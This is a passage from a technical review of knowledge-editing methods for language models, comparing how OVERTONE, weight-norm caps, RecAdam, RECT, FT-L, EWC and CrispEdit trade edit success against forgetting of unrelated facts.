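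The fourth remedy was extra training text. Paraphrases of the edit made leakage worse, while true statements about other properties of the subject reduced it on all four tasks. Those statements closely resembled the prompts in the subject test, so part of that gain may come from training on text similar to the test. Only the cap was tried on fine-tuning. The other three experiments used MEMIT, so they are weak evidence about what would help a fine-tuned model.

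Learn the Inference changes what the edited model is trained to imitate. An unedited model can often use a new fact sensibly if the fact is in its prompt. The method therefore puts "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" before the edit prompt, runs the unedited model, and uses its internal state and output as targets for the edited model, which sees the edit prompt alone. The loss has three parts:

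$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{subject}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}.$$

The first is a KL divergence between the two models' representations of the subject at a middle layer. The second is the KL divergence between their output probabilities, and the third is the usual cross-entropy on the new answer. The output term discourages training from raising the new answer's probability far above the unedited model's. If the unedited model gives "Steve Jobs" a probability of 0.8 when told the fact, raising the edited model's probability to 0.999 increases this term. Removing the output term left ROME with about as much leakage as before, whereas removing the subject term lost only part of the benefit.

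The method reduced leakage in both ROME and MEMIT, but lowered scores on rephrasings by about four or five points in Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues say it could be combined with fine-tuning, but they did not test this. The method requires a model that answers in line with a false statement in its prompt, and edits that can be written as subject, relation and object.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers makes the gain less impressive. Before changing any weights, MEMIT uses gradient descent to find an internal vector that produces the new answer. Ye and colleagues lowered the learning rate of this search from 0.5 to 0.01. On Llama 3.1, MEMIT with this change alone beat MEMIT with Learn the Inference on every measure. The higher rate had produced vectors far larger than those normally found in the model, so much of the overfitting came from a setting that most later methods had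 copied without question.

Ye and colleagues also reran EVOKE on newer models. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 preferred the edit's target to the correct answer on 92% of relation prompts and 71% of multi-hop prompts. They then asked the multi-hop questions in an ordinary chat format, let the models write full replies, and had another language model grade how well the replies agreed with the edit. The fine-tuned Llama scored 17.8 out of 100, while a fine-tuned Qwen3.5 with 9 billion weights scored 49.6, up from 6.4 before editing. A strong model can sometimes avoid the leak by first recalling the edited fact and then working out the consequence. The chat test covered only multi-hop questions, so it doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model would still say that Max Mosley came from London.

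### Tokens of one answer overfit at different rates

Most answers are several tokens long, and some tokens are much harder for the model to predict than others. If an edit changes the US president to Donald Trump, the model may at first give "Donald" a very low probability. But during training it receives the correct earlier tokens, and after "Donald" it already gives "Trump" a high probability. Cross-entropy raises the probability of both tokens at every step, so by the time the model has learned to predict "Donald", it has also been repeatedly trained to predict "Trump", which it could already do.

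Liu and colleagues use the term heterogeneous token overfitting for the way tokens in an edited answer overfit at different rates. They count a token as overfitted once the model assigns it a higher probability than the unedited model assigned to the text it would have produced. When half the tokens in an answer had passed that point, the others were still short of it by widely varying amounts, so no single stopping time suits them all.

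Their remedy, OVERTONE, gives each token its own target. Cross-entropy aims for a probability of 1 on the correct token $y_i$. OVERTONE usually aims for a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{tar}} = \lambda\,\delta_{y_i} + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{flt}},$$

where $\delta_{y_i}$ puts all the probability on $y_i$ and $\pi_{\text{flt}}$ is the model's current prediction after the least likely tokens have been filtered out. The experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.1. If the filtered prediction gives the correct token 0.6 and a rival 0.4, the target is 0.64 and 0.36. If the mixture would leave some other token on top, as often happens in the first few steps, OVERTONE uses $\delta_{y_i}$ alone, so that the old answer doesn't block the edit.

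The loss adds up the distances between target and prediction, with a floor $\epsilon$ for each token:

$$\ell = \sum_i \max\big(D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{tar}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta],\, \epsilon\big).$$

Once a token's KL divergence falls below $\epsilon$, its term is constant and contributes no gradient. If the filter keeps only the correct token, the divergence is $-\log p$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the loss then stops raising that token's probability at 0.951, or log-odds of about 3.

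Liu and colleagues applied OVERTONE to four existing methods, including LoRA and FT-M, which fine-tunes one layer. They tested the methods on single edits from ZsRE.

| Model and method | Generalisation | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, LoRA | 100.0 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
| with OVERTONE | 94.3 | 61.2 | 87.2 |
| Llama 2, FT-M | 99.3 | 54.3 | 93.0 |
| with OVERTONE | 96.8 | 57.1 | 96.5 |
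| Llama 3, FT-M | 99.8 | 40.4 | 79.4 |
| with OVERTONE | 99.8 | 48.6 | 94.8 |

Reliability stayed above 99% throughout. The gain was largest where ordinary training had done the most damage, though on Llama 2 generalisation fell by a few points. After 100 sequential edits, locality was 0.03 for LoRA with cross-entropy and 59.6 with OVERTONE. The benefit may not hold at larger scale. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, trained one matrix of Llama 3 on 3,000 CounterFact edits and measured a locality of 1.83 with OVERTONE and 1.87 with cross-entropy.

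Liu and colleagues also prove that, on average, one OVERTONE step changes unrelated outputs less than one cross-entropy step. The proof assumes that the gradients of unrelated facts point in uniformly random directions. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with name-like subjects showed that real facts do not fit this assumption.

### Whether early stopping is enough

Much of OVERTONE's gain in locality seems to come from stopping each token separately. For LoRA on Llama 2, smoothing the targets without stopping raised locality from 30.4 to 41.1, and adding the stopping rule raised it to 87.2. However, Liu and colleagues did not test the stopping rule without smoothing.

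The simpler option is to apply early stopping to the whole answer. Early stopping normally ends training when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise. An edit comes with no held-out examples, so the only signal available is the loss on the edit itself. In *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the feed-forward weights of one layer in the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on a long series of ZsRE edits, and moved on from each edit as soon as its loss fell below a threshold.

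Stopping earlier helped a little. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.2 let training stop at a probability of about 0.82 instead of 0.99 and increased locality from 27.8 to 34.8. In a separate comparison, removing only the stopping rule lowered locality from 34.0 to 31.5 and portability from 45.9 to 41.1. The unedited model scored 72.6 on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. The edited model scored 53.1 without early stopping and 58.8 with it, so most of the drop remained.

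Stopping early has limited benefit because most of the change in log-odds happens before the model has learned the edit. Suppose the new answer starts with a probability of one in ten thousand, which is plausible for an answer chosen to be false. Its log-odds are then −9.2. Raising the probability to 0.9 increases the log-odds by 11.4, and continuing to 0.999 adds another 4.7. Stopping at 0.9 therefore avoids only 29% of the total increase, and the other 71% can still disturb unrelated facts. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, a probability threshold alone raised locality only from 1.87 to 2.02.

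## Limiting how far the weights may move

Early stopping limits damage indirectly, by cutting training short. A more direct approach is to limit how far the weights may move from their original values and let training continue within that limit. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues proposed this in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020), one of the first studies of how to change facts stored in a transformer. Later papers often use a version called FT-L as a baseline, and it usually scores badly.

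### From a limit on loss to a limit on distance

Plain fine-tuning minimises the average loss on the training sentences that state the changed facts. Ideally, Zhu and colleagues would add a constraint on the average loss over the sentences that support all the other facts. If $\bar{L}_M$ and $\bar{L}_U$ are these two averages and $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \bar{L}_M(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{L}_U(\theta) \le \bar{L}_U(\theta_0) + \varepsilon.$$

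The average loss on the unchanged facts may rise by at most $\varepsilon$. This is weaker than requiring identical outputs, because small decreases in loss on many facts can offset large increases on a few. The constraint also takes a lot of computation to enforce, because it covers almost all of the training sentences every time the weights change, and one of the study's two datasets has nearly 1.3 million of them.

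They therefore replace the constraint with a much simpler one, a norm constraint:

$$\|\theta - \theta_0\| \le \delta.$$

Checking it takes one subtraction per weight and no unchanged facts at all. The replacement relies on the loss being continuous around the original weights. Suppose that near $\theta_0$ the loss $L(x';\theta)$ on a sentence $x'$ about an unchanged fact rises by at most $C$ per unit of distance. Then

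$$L(x';\theta) - L(x';\theta_0) \le C\,\|\theta - \theta_0\| \le C\,\delta,$$

so a small enough $\delta$ keeps the loss within any chosen tolerance. But nobody measures $C$, which differs between facts and between directions of movement. The reasoning also works only one way. Weights close to the original give similar answers, but weights far from it need not give different ones, so the cap can rule out harmless changes that would have helped the edit.

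### Pulling the weights back after each step

Zhu and colleagues use projected gradient descent to keep the weights within the limit. Each round takes an ordinary Adam step on the changed facts. If the new weights fall outside the limit, the algorithm replaces them with the nearest weights within it before the next step.

The nearest point depends on how one measures distance. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and its projection shrinks the whole change, $\Delta = \theta - \theta_0$, by a single factor:

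$$\Delta \leftarrow c\,\Delta, \qquad c = \min\big(1,\; \delta / \|\Delta\|_2\big).$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single weight. Its projection treats each weight separately and cuts off whatever exceeds $\delta$:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \max\big(-\delta,\; \min(\delta,\, \Delta_i)\big).$$

Take a model with three weights and a cap of 0.35.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
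|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| After a training step | 1.60 | −0.70 | 0.50 |
| Change | +0.60 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| After L2 projection | 1.30 | −0.60 | 0.35 |
| After L-infinity projection | 1.35 | −0.70 | 0.50 |

The change has length $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.04 + 0.09} = 0.7$, twice the cap, so the L2 projection halves all three changes. The L-infinity projection trims only the change to the first weight, because the other two weights moved by less than 0.35.

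Now suppose the next step adds +0.10, −0.20 and +0.10. Under L-infinity, the total changes would be +0.45, −0.40 and +0.40, and the projection cuts each to 0.35 in size. Every weight is at its limit, so the changes differ only in sign. Under L2, the changes after projection are about +0.25, −0.19 and +0.16, so some weights still move more than others.

The same $\delta$ allows very different distances under the two norms. With $N$ weights, an L-infinity cap allows a straight-line distance of up to $\delta\sqrt{N}$. In BERT-Base, the smaller of the two BERT models in the study, one transformer block has about 7 million weights. A cap of 0.004 therefore allows a distance of up to about 11 in one block and 37 across all twelve. Zhu and colleagues tried both norms and found L-infinity consistently more stable.

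### Changing 32 facts in BERT

BERT is an early language model that fills in a masked word instead of continuing a text. Zhu and colleagues tested BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights, on T-REx, a collection of 34,039 facts with supporting sentences from Wikipedia. One fact is that the dancer Natalie Lowe was born in Sydney. To change this fact, they replaced "Sydney" with another birthplace, such as London, in every supporting sentence. They tested the model on "Natalie Lowe was born in", followed by a mask. This wording differs from the training sentences, so the score on changed facts measures generalisation more than reliability.

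They first trained BERT-Base on the original facts, which raised its accuracy from 28.9% to 50.5%. They then changed 32 facts by training one block at a time.

| Weights trained | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 50.5% |
| First block, no cap | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Sixth block, no cap | 77.5% | 15.1% |
| Last block, no cap | 82.5% | 1.1% |
| Last block, with cap | 77.8% | 43.4% |

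Freezing eleven of the twelve blocks gave almost no protection by itself, since training the last block without a cap on how far its weights could move still wiped out nearly all the other facts. Adding the cap preserved most of them and lowered the score on the changed facts by less than five points. This comparison is the strongest evidence for the method, because both runs used the same model and data and trained the same block.

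The remaining damage is large compared with the edit. Accuracy fell from 50.5% to 43.4% over about 34,000 facts, a net loss of some 2,400 correct answers, while the edit added about 25 new ones. The number of disturbed answers could be higher, because accuracy doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, and newly correct answers offset some of the losses.

### One block, all blocks and more facts

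Training the best single block beat training all blocks in both BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large when the cap was tuned separately for each choice of weights. Zhu and colleagues point out that the capped one-block runs are not a special case of the capped full-model runs, because their caps can differ. If the best cap for the full model is 0.001, for example, no single block in that run can move by 0.004, even if every other block stays still.

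They give more detailed figures for another model, Facts as Experts, which attaches an editable table of facts to a BERT-style transformer. Changing only the table corrected 46.9% of the 32 facts and left accuracy on the others at 60.4%. To do better, they also had to train weights.

| Weights trained in Facts as Experts | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| None, table only | 46.9% | 60.4% |
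| Only those outside the transformer | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Those and one middle block | 78.1% | 45.2% |
| Those and the last block | 81.3% | 41.1% |
| All | 75.0% | 53.4% |

Training all the weights did more damage than the best partial choice and less than the two worst. The interference kernel predicts this pattern, since the damage from training everything is an average over the parts. The comparison is only approximate, because the two most damaging runs also taught the model more of the new facts. But it is one of the few published comparisons of partial fine-tuning with capped global fine-tuning in the same model.

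The method performed poorly with larger numbers of facts. With 512 changed facts in T-REx, training the last block of BERT-Base gave 69.9% accuracy on the changed facts and only 14.7% on the rest. Training the first block gave 72.9% and 21.1%. On ZsRE, accuracy also fell as Zhu and colleagues increased the number of changed facts from 32 to 2,048, and it fell most on the unchanged facts. In both datasets, the best block to train shifted from the last to the first as the number of changed facts grew.

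They attribute the decline to the small capacity of a single block. That is probably not the whole explanation, since a block has about 7 million weights and each T-REx answer is a single token. Kaplan and colleagues' later experiment with random identifiers also suggests that forgetting comes more from overlap between facts than from lack of room, although they trained whole models rather than one block. A cap also limits how far the weights can move to fit all the changed facts together. Fitting more facts may require a looser cap, which protects the unchanged facts less.

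Zhu and colleagues tried filling half of every training batch with sentences about facts that should stay the same. In preliminary tests, this did not prevent forgetting on its own. Combined with the cap, it made little difference when they changed 32 facts. With the last block trained, the model scored 74.3% on the changed facts and 46.5% on the others. The results for 512 facts were mixed.

| Block of BERT-Base trained, 512 facts | Changed facts only (changed / other) | Unchanged facts mixed in (changed / other) |
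|---|---|---|
| First | 72.9% / 21.1% | 73.3% / 18.5% |
| Sixth | 71.1% / 16.2% | 76.0% / 8.7% |
| Last | 69.9% / 14.7% | 70.6% / 15.3% |

Although each batch was balanced, ten passes of training used every sentence about a changed fact ten times, but only about a tenth of the other sentences even once. Drawing sentences at random from all the facts removed this imbalance, but accuracy on the changed facts then fell to about 50%, no higher than on the other facts.

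### Choosing the cap

If $\delta$ is too small, the model can't learn the new facts, and if it is too large, the cap does nothing. Zhu and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest average of accuracy on the changed facts and accuracy on the rest. They report three settings for the first block of a BERT-Base model that skipped the preliminary training on T-REx and started at 28.9% accuracy.

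| Cap on each weight | Changed facts | Other facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 27.8% | 21.7% |
| 0.002 | 58.1% | 23.5% | 40.8% |
| 0.004 | 71.3% | 17.7% | 44.5% |

The average is highest at a cap of 0.004, but it gives the 32 changed facts as a group the same influence as the 34,007 others. Moving from 0.002 to 0.004 gains about four changed facts and loses nearly 2,000 others. Someone who mainly wanted to protect existing knowledge would choose a tighter cap, so the published scores reflect a particular view of how much an edit matters. Choosing a cap this way also requires a test on unchanged facts, even though the training can be done without them.

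An equal cap on every weight is crude because the loss on preserved facts can be far more sensitive to one weight than to another. Suppose an edit needs two weights to change by a total of 1, in any proportion. Moving them by $a$ and $b$ raises the loss on preserved facts by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(100a^2 + b^2).$$

The second weight could make the whole change alone, with a damage of 0.5 to the model's other knowledge. If both weights have the same cap, the smallest cap that permits the edit is 0.5, which forces both weights to move by 0.5 and raises the damage to 12.6. A cap of 1 lets the second weight make the whole change, but it also lets the first weight do so, with a damage of 50. The loss on the edit is the same in both cases, so minimizing it does not favor the less damaging change. Both changes also move the weights the same distance, which is why distance alone predicts forgetting poorly.

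Zhu and colleagues knew of this weakness. They tried a rough version of a limit based on the Fisher information, which estimates how much each direction matters, but it did no better than the equal cap.

### RecAdam's fading penalty

A cap has no effect until a weight reaches it, whereas a penalty grows with a weight's distance from its original value and so pulls on the weights from the first movement. In their survey, Wang and colleagues present RecAdam as an editing method of this kind that combines a norm constraint with an annealing schedule. But *Recall and Learn* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2020) introduced RecAdam to improve fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and did not edit any facts.

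They begin with the loss on the original training data, which they no longer have. Near the pretrained weights $\theta^*$, where that loss should be close to a minimum, they approximate it by a quadratic whose steepness along each weight depends on the Fisher information. Estimating this would again require the original data, so they assume that it is the same for every weight. What remains is the squared distance:

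$$L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2.$$

For lack of data, this derivation assumes that the weights are equally important, and Chen and colleagues offer no evidence for that assumption.

The full loss then shifts gradually from the old knowledge to the new task:

$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda(t)\,L_{\text{new}} + (1 - \lambda(t))\,L_{\text{old}}, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}.$$

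Here $t$ is the training step, $t_0$ is the midpoint of the shift, and $k$ sets its speed. With $k = 0.1$ and $t_0 = 250$, which are among the values they tried, $\lambda$ is 0.007 at step 200 and 0.993 at step 300. The penalty is therefore almost fully on until step 200 and almost fully off from step 300.

RecAdam is named for its change to the Adam optimiser, which applies the penalty's pull separately, after Adam has scaled the gradients, so that its strength is the same for every weight. If the penalty were part of the loss, Adam would divide its gradient by the recent size of each weight's total gradient. This would weaken the pull on weights with large gradients on the new task, which are the ones most likely to move.

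The survey's formula uses the plain distance $\|\theta - \theta^*\|$ instead of its square, so the penalty pulls the weights back with constant strength rather than pulling harder as they move away. The original method also uses the penalty without a hard cap on how far the weights may move.

Training all the weights of BERT-Base with RecAdam, which penalizes distance from the pretrained weights, raised the average of its median scores on eight language tasks from 83.2 to 84.3. On the four tasks with the least training data, the average rose more, from 77.0 to 78.7. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues started from random weights and let the penalty pull the model towards the pretrained ones. Starting from the pretrained weights, as an edit must, gave 78.3 on the same four tasks. They measured forgetting only as distance from the pretrained weights, which the penalty reduces by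 design.

The schedule looks poorly suited to an edit. The penalty is zero at the pretrained weights, and the steps towards the new fact are tiny while $\lambda$ is near zero, so the model would hardly move at first. It would then train with almost no limit on how far its weights could move.

### RECT's selection of changes

RECT limits how many weights change. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed it for the local editors ROME and MEMIT in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. They apply it after the editor has calculated its update, and rank changes by relative size. Wang and colleagues describe it differently, as modifying only the parameters with the largest numerical updates during fine-tuning.

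For an original matrix $W$ and an update $\Delta W$, RECT calculates

$$\delta_{ij} = \left|\frac{\Delta W_{ij}}{W_{ij}}\right|$$

for every entry. It keeps the entries of $\Delta W$ with the highest values, for example the top 40%, and sets the rest to zero. In the three-weight example, the changes of +0.60, −0.20 and +0.30 have relative sizes of 0.6, 0.4 and 1.5. If RECT may keep only one, it keeps the third, whereas the survey's version would keep the first.

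The selection does nearly the opposite of the L-infinity cap, which trims the largest changes and leaves the small ones alone. Gu and colleagues suppose that the large relative changes encode the new fact and that the small ones mostly fit noise. They based this on ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, in which only 20% of the entries in the update exceeded 7.7% of the original weight. The changes accumulate, however, and after 15 successive edits 73% of the entries exceeded 7.7%.

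Keeping the top 40% preserved more than 94% of the editors' reliability and generalisation and improved locality. Keeping a random 40% did worse. The edited GPT-2 XL also retained more of its ability on tasks such as summarisation and question answering, though not clearly on sentiment analysis. Keeping only 20% could harm the edit itself.

Gu and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned model, so it is uncertain whether this would help one. Sun and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, since they reduced leakage by undoing the largest changes, not the smallest. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two groups used different models and may have ranked changes differently.

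Gu and colleagues left open whether RECT works for larger numbers of edits. Yang and colleagues later tested it on 3,000 ZsRE edits. Reliability was 0.03% in Llama 3, 0.17% in Mistral and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and Llama 3's capability average fell from 57.3 to 15.0. MEMIT without RECT reached 26.2% reliability in Llama 3. But Yang and colleagues describe their RECT as an extension of ROME and have no matching run of ROME alone, so the poor results may come from ROME rather than from RECT's selection.

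### FT-L, the version that became a baseline

The ROME paper turned Zhu and colleagues' method into a standard baseline for GPT models. Meng and colleagues applied the L-infinity cap to one MLP matrix in the first layer and trained that matrix on one edit at a time. They chose the layer and the cap by testing a few combinations on 50 CounterFact edits. The next table compares this capped version with their uncapped fine-tuning, using CounterFact's original, lenient scoring.

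| Model and method | Edited prompt | Rephrasings | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with cap | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with cap | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |

The capped version protected neighbouring facts well and learned nearly every edited prompt, but it succeeded on fewer than half of the rephrasings. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the capped GPT-2 XL wrote in one continuation that Curie worked with other scientists to develop vaccines. Given the opening "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", it went back to writing about the discovery of radium.

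In GPT-J, the uncapped runs trained layer 21 and the capped runs trained layer 0, so some of the difference in their results may come from the layer rather than the cap.

With the settings used, nearly every weight in the matrix also ended up moving by the same amount, up or down, whether or not it mattered to the edit. Both versions used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0005, and Adam's first step moves almost every weight by about the learning rate. The cap was 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL, so one step was enough to reach it. For GPT-J it was 0.00005, a tenth of the first step, so the projection cut nearly every change back to that size.

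Yang and colleagues later made 1,000 edits in each of three newer models and had the models write out their answers. FT-L's reliability was 0.0% on ZsRE in Llama 3 and Mistral and 0.1% in Qwen2.5. Reliability hardly improved when they replaced depth-first training, which finishes each edit before starting the next, with repeated passes over all the edits.

An overly tight cap cannot be the main reason for these low scores, because FT-L also damaged the model's other abilities. In Llama 3, it reduced the capability average from 57.3 to 15.0 with depth-first training, and to 23.5 with repeated passes. A model whose weights had barely moved would have kept its abilities. This happened with RoseLoRA, another method in the same comparison, which restricts which weights can change so severely that it learned only 0.3% of the edits, while capability stayed at 57.1. Weights can move far despite a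 cap if an implementation measures it afresh from the current weights before each edit, since a weight can then move by up to 1,000 times the cap over 1,000 edits.

Yang and colleagues blame the training target, because their FT-L calculates the loss only on the last token of the answer. An edit to "Boris Johnson" therefore trains the model on the end of the surname but not on "Boris", which it has to produce first when it writes the answer itself. FT-M, which trains on the whole answer, reached 75.3% in Llama 3 with depth-first training and 99.7% with repeated passes. The comparison is between two complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cap.

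For every method, Yang and colleagues also added a marker to the end of each answer to teach the models when to stop, which could have made the fault worse. If FT-L's loss covered only the last token of this longer target, it trained the models only on the marker, not on any part of the fact. That would explain scores of almost exactly zero, even on one-word answers.

None of this applies to the original experiments on T-REx, where every answer was one token. Zhu and colleagues also trained on many facts together, in batches of 128 sentences. In the run with 512 facts, each fact had an average of about 28 supporting sentences, whereas Meng and colleagues trained on a single prompt. This may explain why the cap lowered scores on reworded questions by less than five points in Zhu and colleagues' experiments but by 39 points in Meng and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 XL.

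The near-zero scores are therefore poor evidence against limiting weight movement. Zhu and colleagues' own results are stronger evidence, because even with suitable training text and a tuned cap, changing 32 facts in one block made BERT-Base lose about 2,400 others.

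## Protecting the weight directions that other knowledge depends on

A cap on distance limits harmful and harmless weight changes of the same length equally, so several methods estimate which changes are harmful and restrict mainly those.

### The quadratic constraint

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss on a sample of text that represents the knowledge to preserve, and let $\Delta$ be the change from the original weights $\theta_0$. A Taylor expansion gives

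$$L(\theta_0 + \Delta) - L(\theta_0) = g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta + \text{terms of order } \|\Delta\|^3,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $L$ at the original weights and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives. If the original weights minimise $L$, then $g$ is zero and the linear term vanishes. Zhu and colleagues assume this in an appendix, on the grounds that a model with only a few changed facts is still at the minimum for all the others. For small changes, the limit on damage then becomes

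$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \varepsilon.$$

If $H$ is diagonal, each weight adds half its curvature times its squared movement to the estimated loss. For example, moving a weight by 1 adds 5 if its curvature is 10 and 0.05 if its curvature is 0.1.

The directions of high and low curvature rarely line up with single weights. Suppose the loss on preserved knowledge is $5(a+b)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the movements of two weights. Moving either weight alone by 1 raises the loss by 5, but raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves it unchanged. The effect on the loss therefore depends on the direction, meaning the combination of movements across many weights. The full Hessian covers every direction, but it is far too large to store. One MLP matrix in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 has 59 million weights, so its Hessian would have about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ entries.

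### Fisher information and elastic weight consolidation

The usual substitute is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to each direction of movement:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big].$$

The diagonal entry $F_i$ of the Fisher information matrix is the average squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to weight $i$. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives three reasons for using this matrix: it equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, it requires only first derivatives, and it never produces a negative penalty for moving a weight.

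Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), keeps only the diagonal and adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2.$$

The penalty grows as each weight moves away from its value before fine-tuning, and it grows faster for weights that matter more to the old task. RecAdam's penalty has the same form with every $F_i$ equal.

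Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits rather than facts. They trained a small network to recognise the digits, then retrained it on the same images with the pixels shuffled in a fixed way, and then on further shuffles. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the next task properly. EWC reduced the forgetting and still let the network learn the next task. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting with EWC, and slightly slower learning.

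In another of the original experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a single Atari game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high Fisher information did less harm than uniform noise. Noise restricted to directions with no Fisher information did as much damage as the noise that mostly spared important weights, even though it should have been harmless. They concluded that their method underestimated how much some weights mattered.

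Fisher information has produced mixed results in model editing. The version that failed to beat Zhu and colleagues' equal cap was an approximation computed in batches of 128, because the exact calculation needs a separate gradient for each example and would have taken too much computation. Averaging the gradients in a batch before squaring them may have understated some weights' importance, since gradients of +1 and −1 average to zero. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports better results with a diagonal Fisher penalty. The edited model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, rose from 10.83 after 200 CounterFact edits to 11.11 after 1,000, a smaller increase than with AlphaEdit or RECT.

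In *KORE*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to LLaVA-v1.5, a 7-billion-weight model that reads images and text. Training with LoRA lowered its score for retained abilities from 46.7 to 33.5, and adding EWC raised that only to 35.1. EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which may be part of the problem. In the example of two weights whose effects cancel, the diagonal gives a penalty of 10 to a change that should have none.

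### How CrispEdit measures damage

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the matrix and uses it to filter the training updates. It minimises the loss on the edits while limiting how much the model changes on a reference sample.

They start without assuming that the linear term is zero, because developers usually stop training a language model before its loss reaches a minimum, and the reference sample differs from the original training data. If the slope and curvature are both 0.1, a movement of 0.1 changes the loss by 0.01 through the linear term and by only 0.0005 through the quadratic term, so ignoring the linear term would miss most of the change.

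Ikram and colleagues therefore measure change with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part. If $\ell$ is the loss on a reference example, and $z_0$ and $z$ are the model's logits before and after the edit, it is

$$D(z, z_0) = \ell(z) - \ell(z_0) - \nabla \ell(z_0)^\top (z - z_0).$$

Both the divergence and its gradient are zero at the original weights, even if those weights don't minimise the loss, so the expansion starts with the quadratic term. For cross-entropy, $D$ equals the KL divergence from the original model's probabilities to the edited model's, which doesn't depend on the correct answer. The constraint therefore protects whatever the model predicted before the edit, right or wrong, as the definition of locality requires.

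The quadratic term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top G \Delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top H_z\, J\big].$$

Here $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, as in the interference kernel, and $H_z$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. To first order, $J\Delta$ is the change in the logits, so the penalty is the average squared change on the reference text, weighted by how much that change alters the probabilities. For a language model trained with cross-entropy, $G$ equals the Fisher information matrix.

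To make $G$ small enough to store, CrispEdit uses Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which treats each layer separately. If $a$ is the input to a weight matrix and $s$ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to its output, then

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[s s^\top].$$

$A$ records which input directions the reference text uses, and $S$ records which output directions affect the predictions. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the entire other matrix. The approximation assumes that the inputs and the output gradients vary independently. For the Llama 3 matrix, it reduces $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ entries to about 222 million.

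### Filtering each gradient

The curvature of a combined direction is the product of an eigenvalue of $S$ and an eigenvalue of $A$. In the next example, $S$ and $A$ each have two eigenvalues.

| | Input direction in common use (1) | Input direction in rare use (0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Output direction with a large effect (10) | 10 | 0.2 |
| Output direction with a small effect (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.01 |

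At each training step, CrispEdit computes the gradient $Q$ of the edit loss, rotates it into these directions, sets the high-curvature entries to zero and rotates it back:

$$Q_{\text{proj}} = U_{\text{out}}\big((U_{\text{out}}^\top\, Q\, U_{\text{in}}) \odot M\big)\,U_{\text{in}}^\top.$$

The columns of $U_{\text{out}}$ and $U_{\text{in}}$ are the eigenvectors of $S$ and $A$. The mask $M$ contains a 1 for each direction to keep and a 0 for each to remove, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. CrispEdit removes the sharpest directions first, stopping once the removed directions account for a threshold share $\gamma$ of the total curvature. The four curvatures in the table add up to 10.71, so a threshold of 0.9 removes only the direction with curvature 10, while 0.99 removes all but the direction with curvature 0.01. CrispEdit can compute the factors once and reuse them for later edits.

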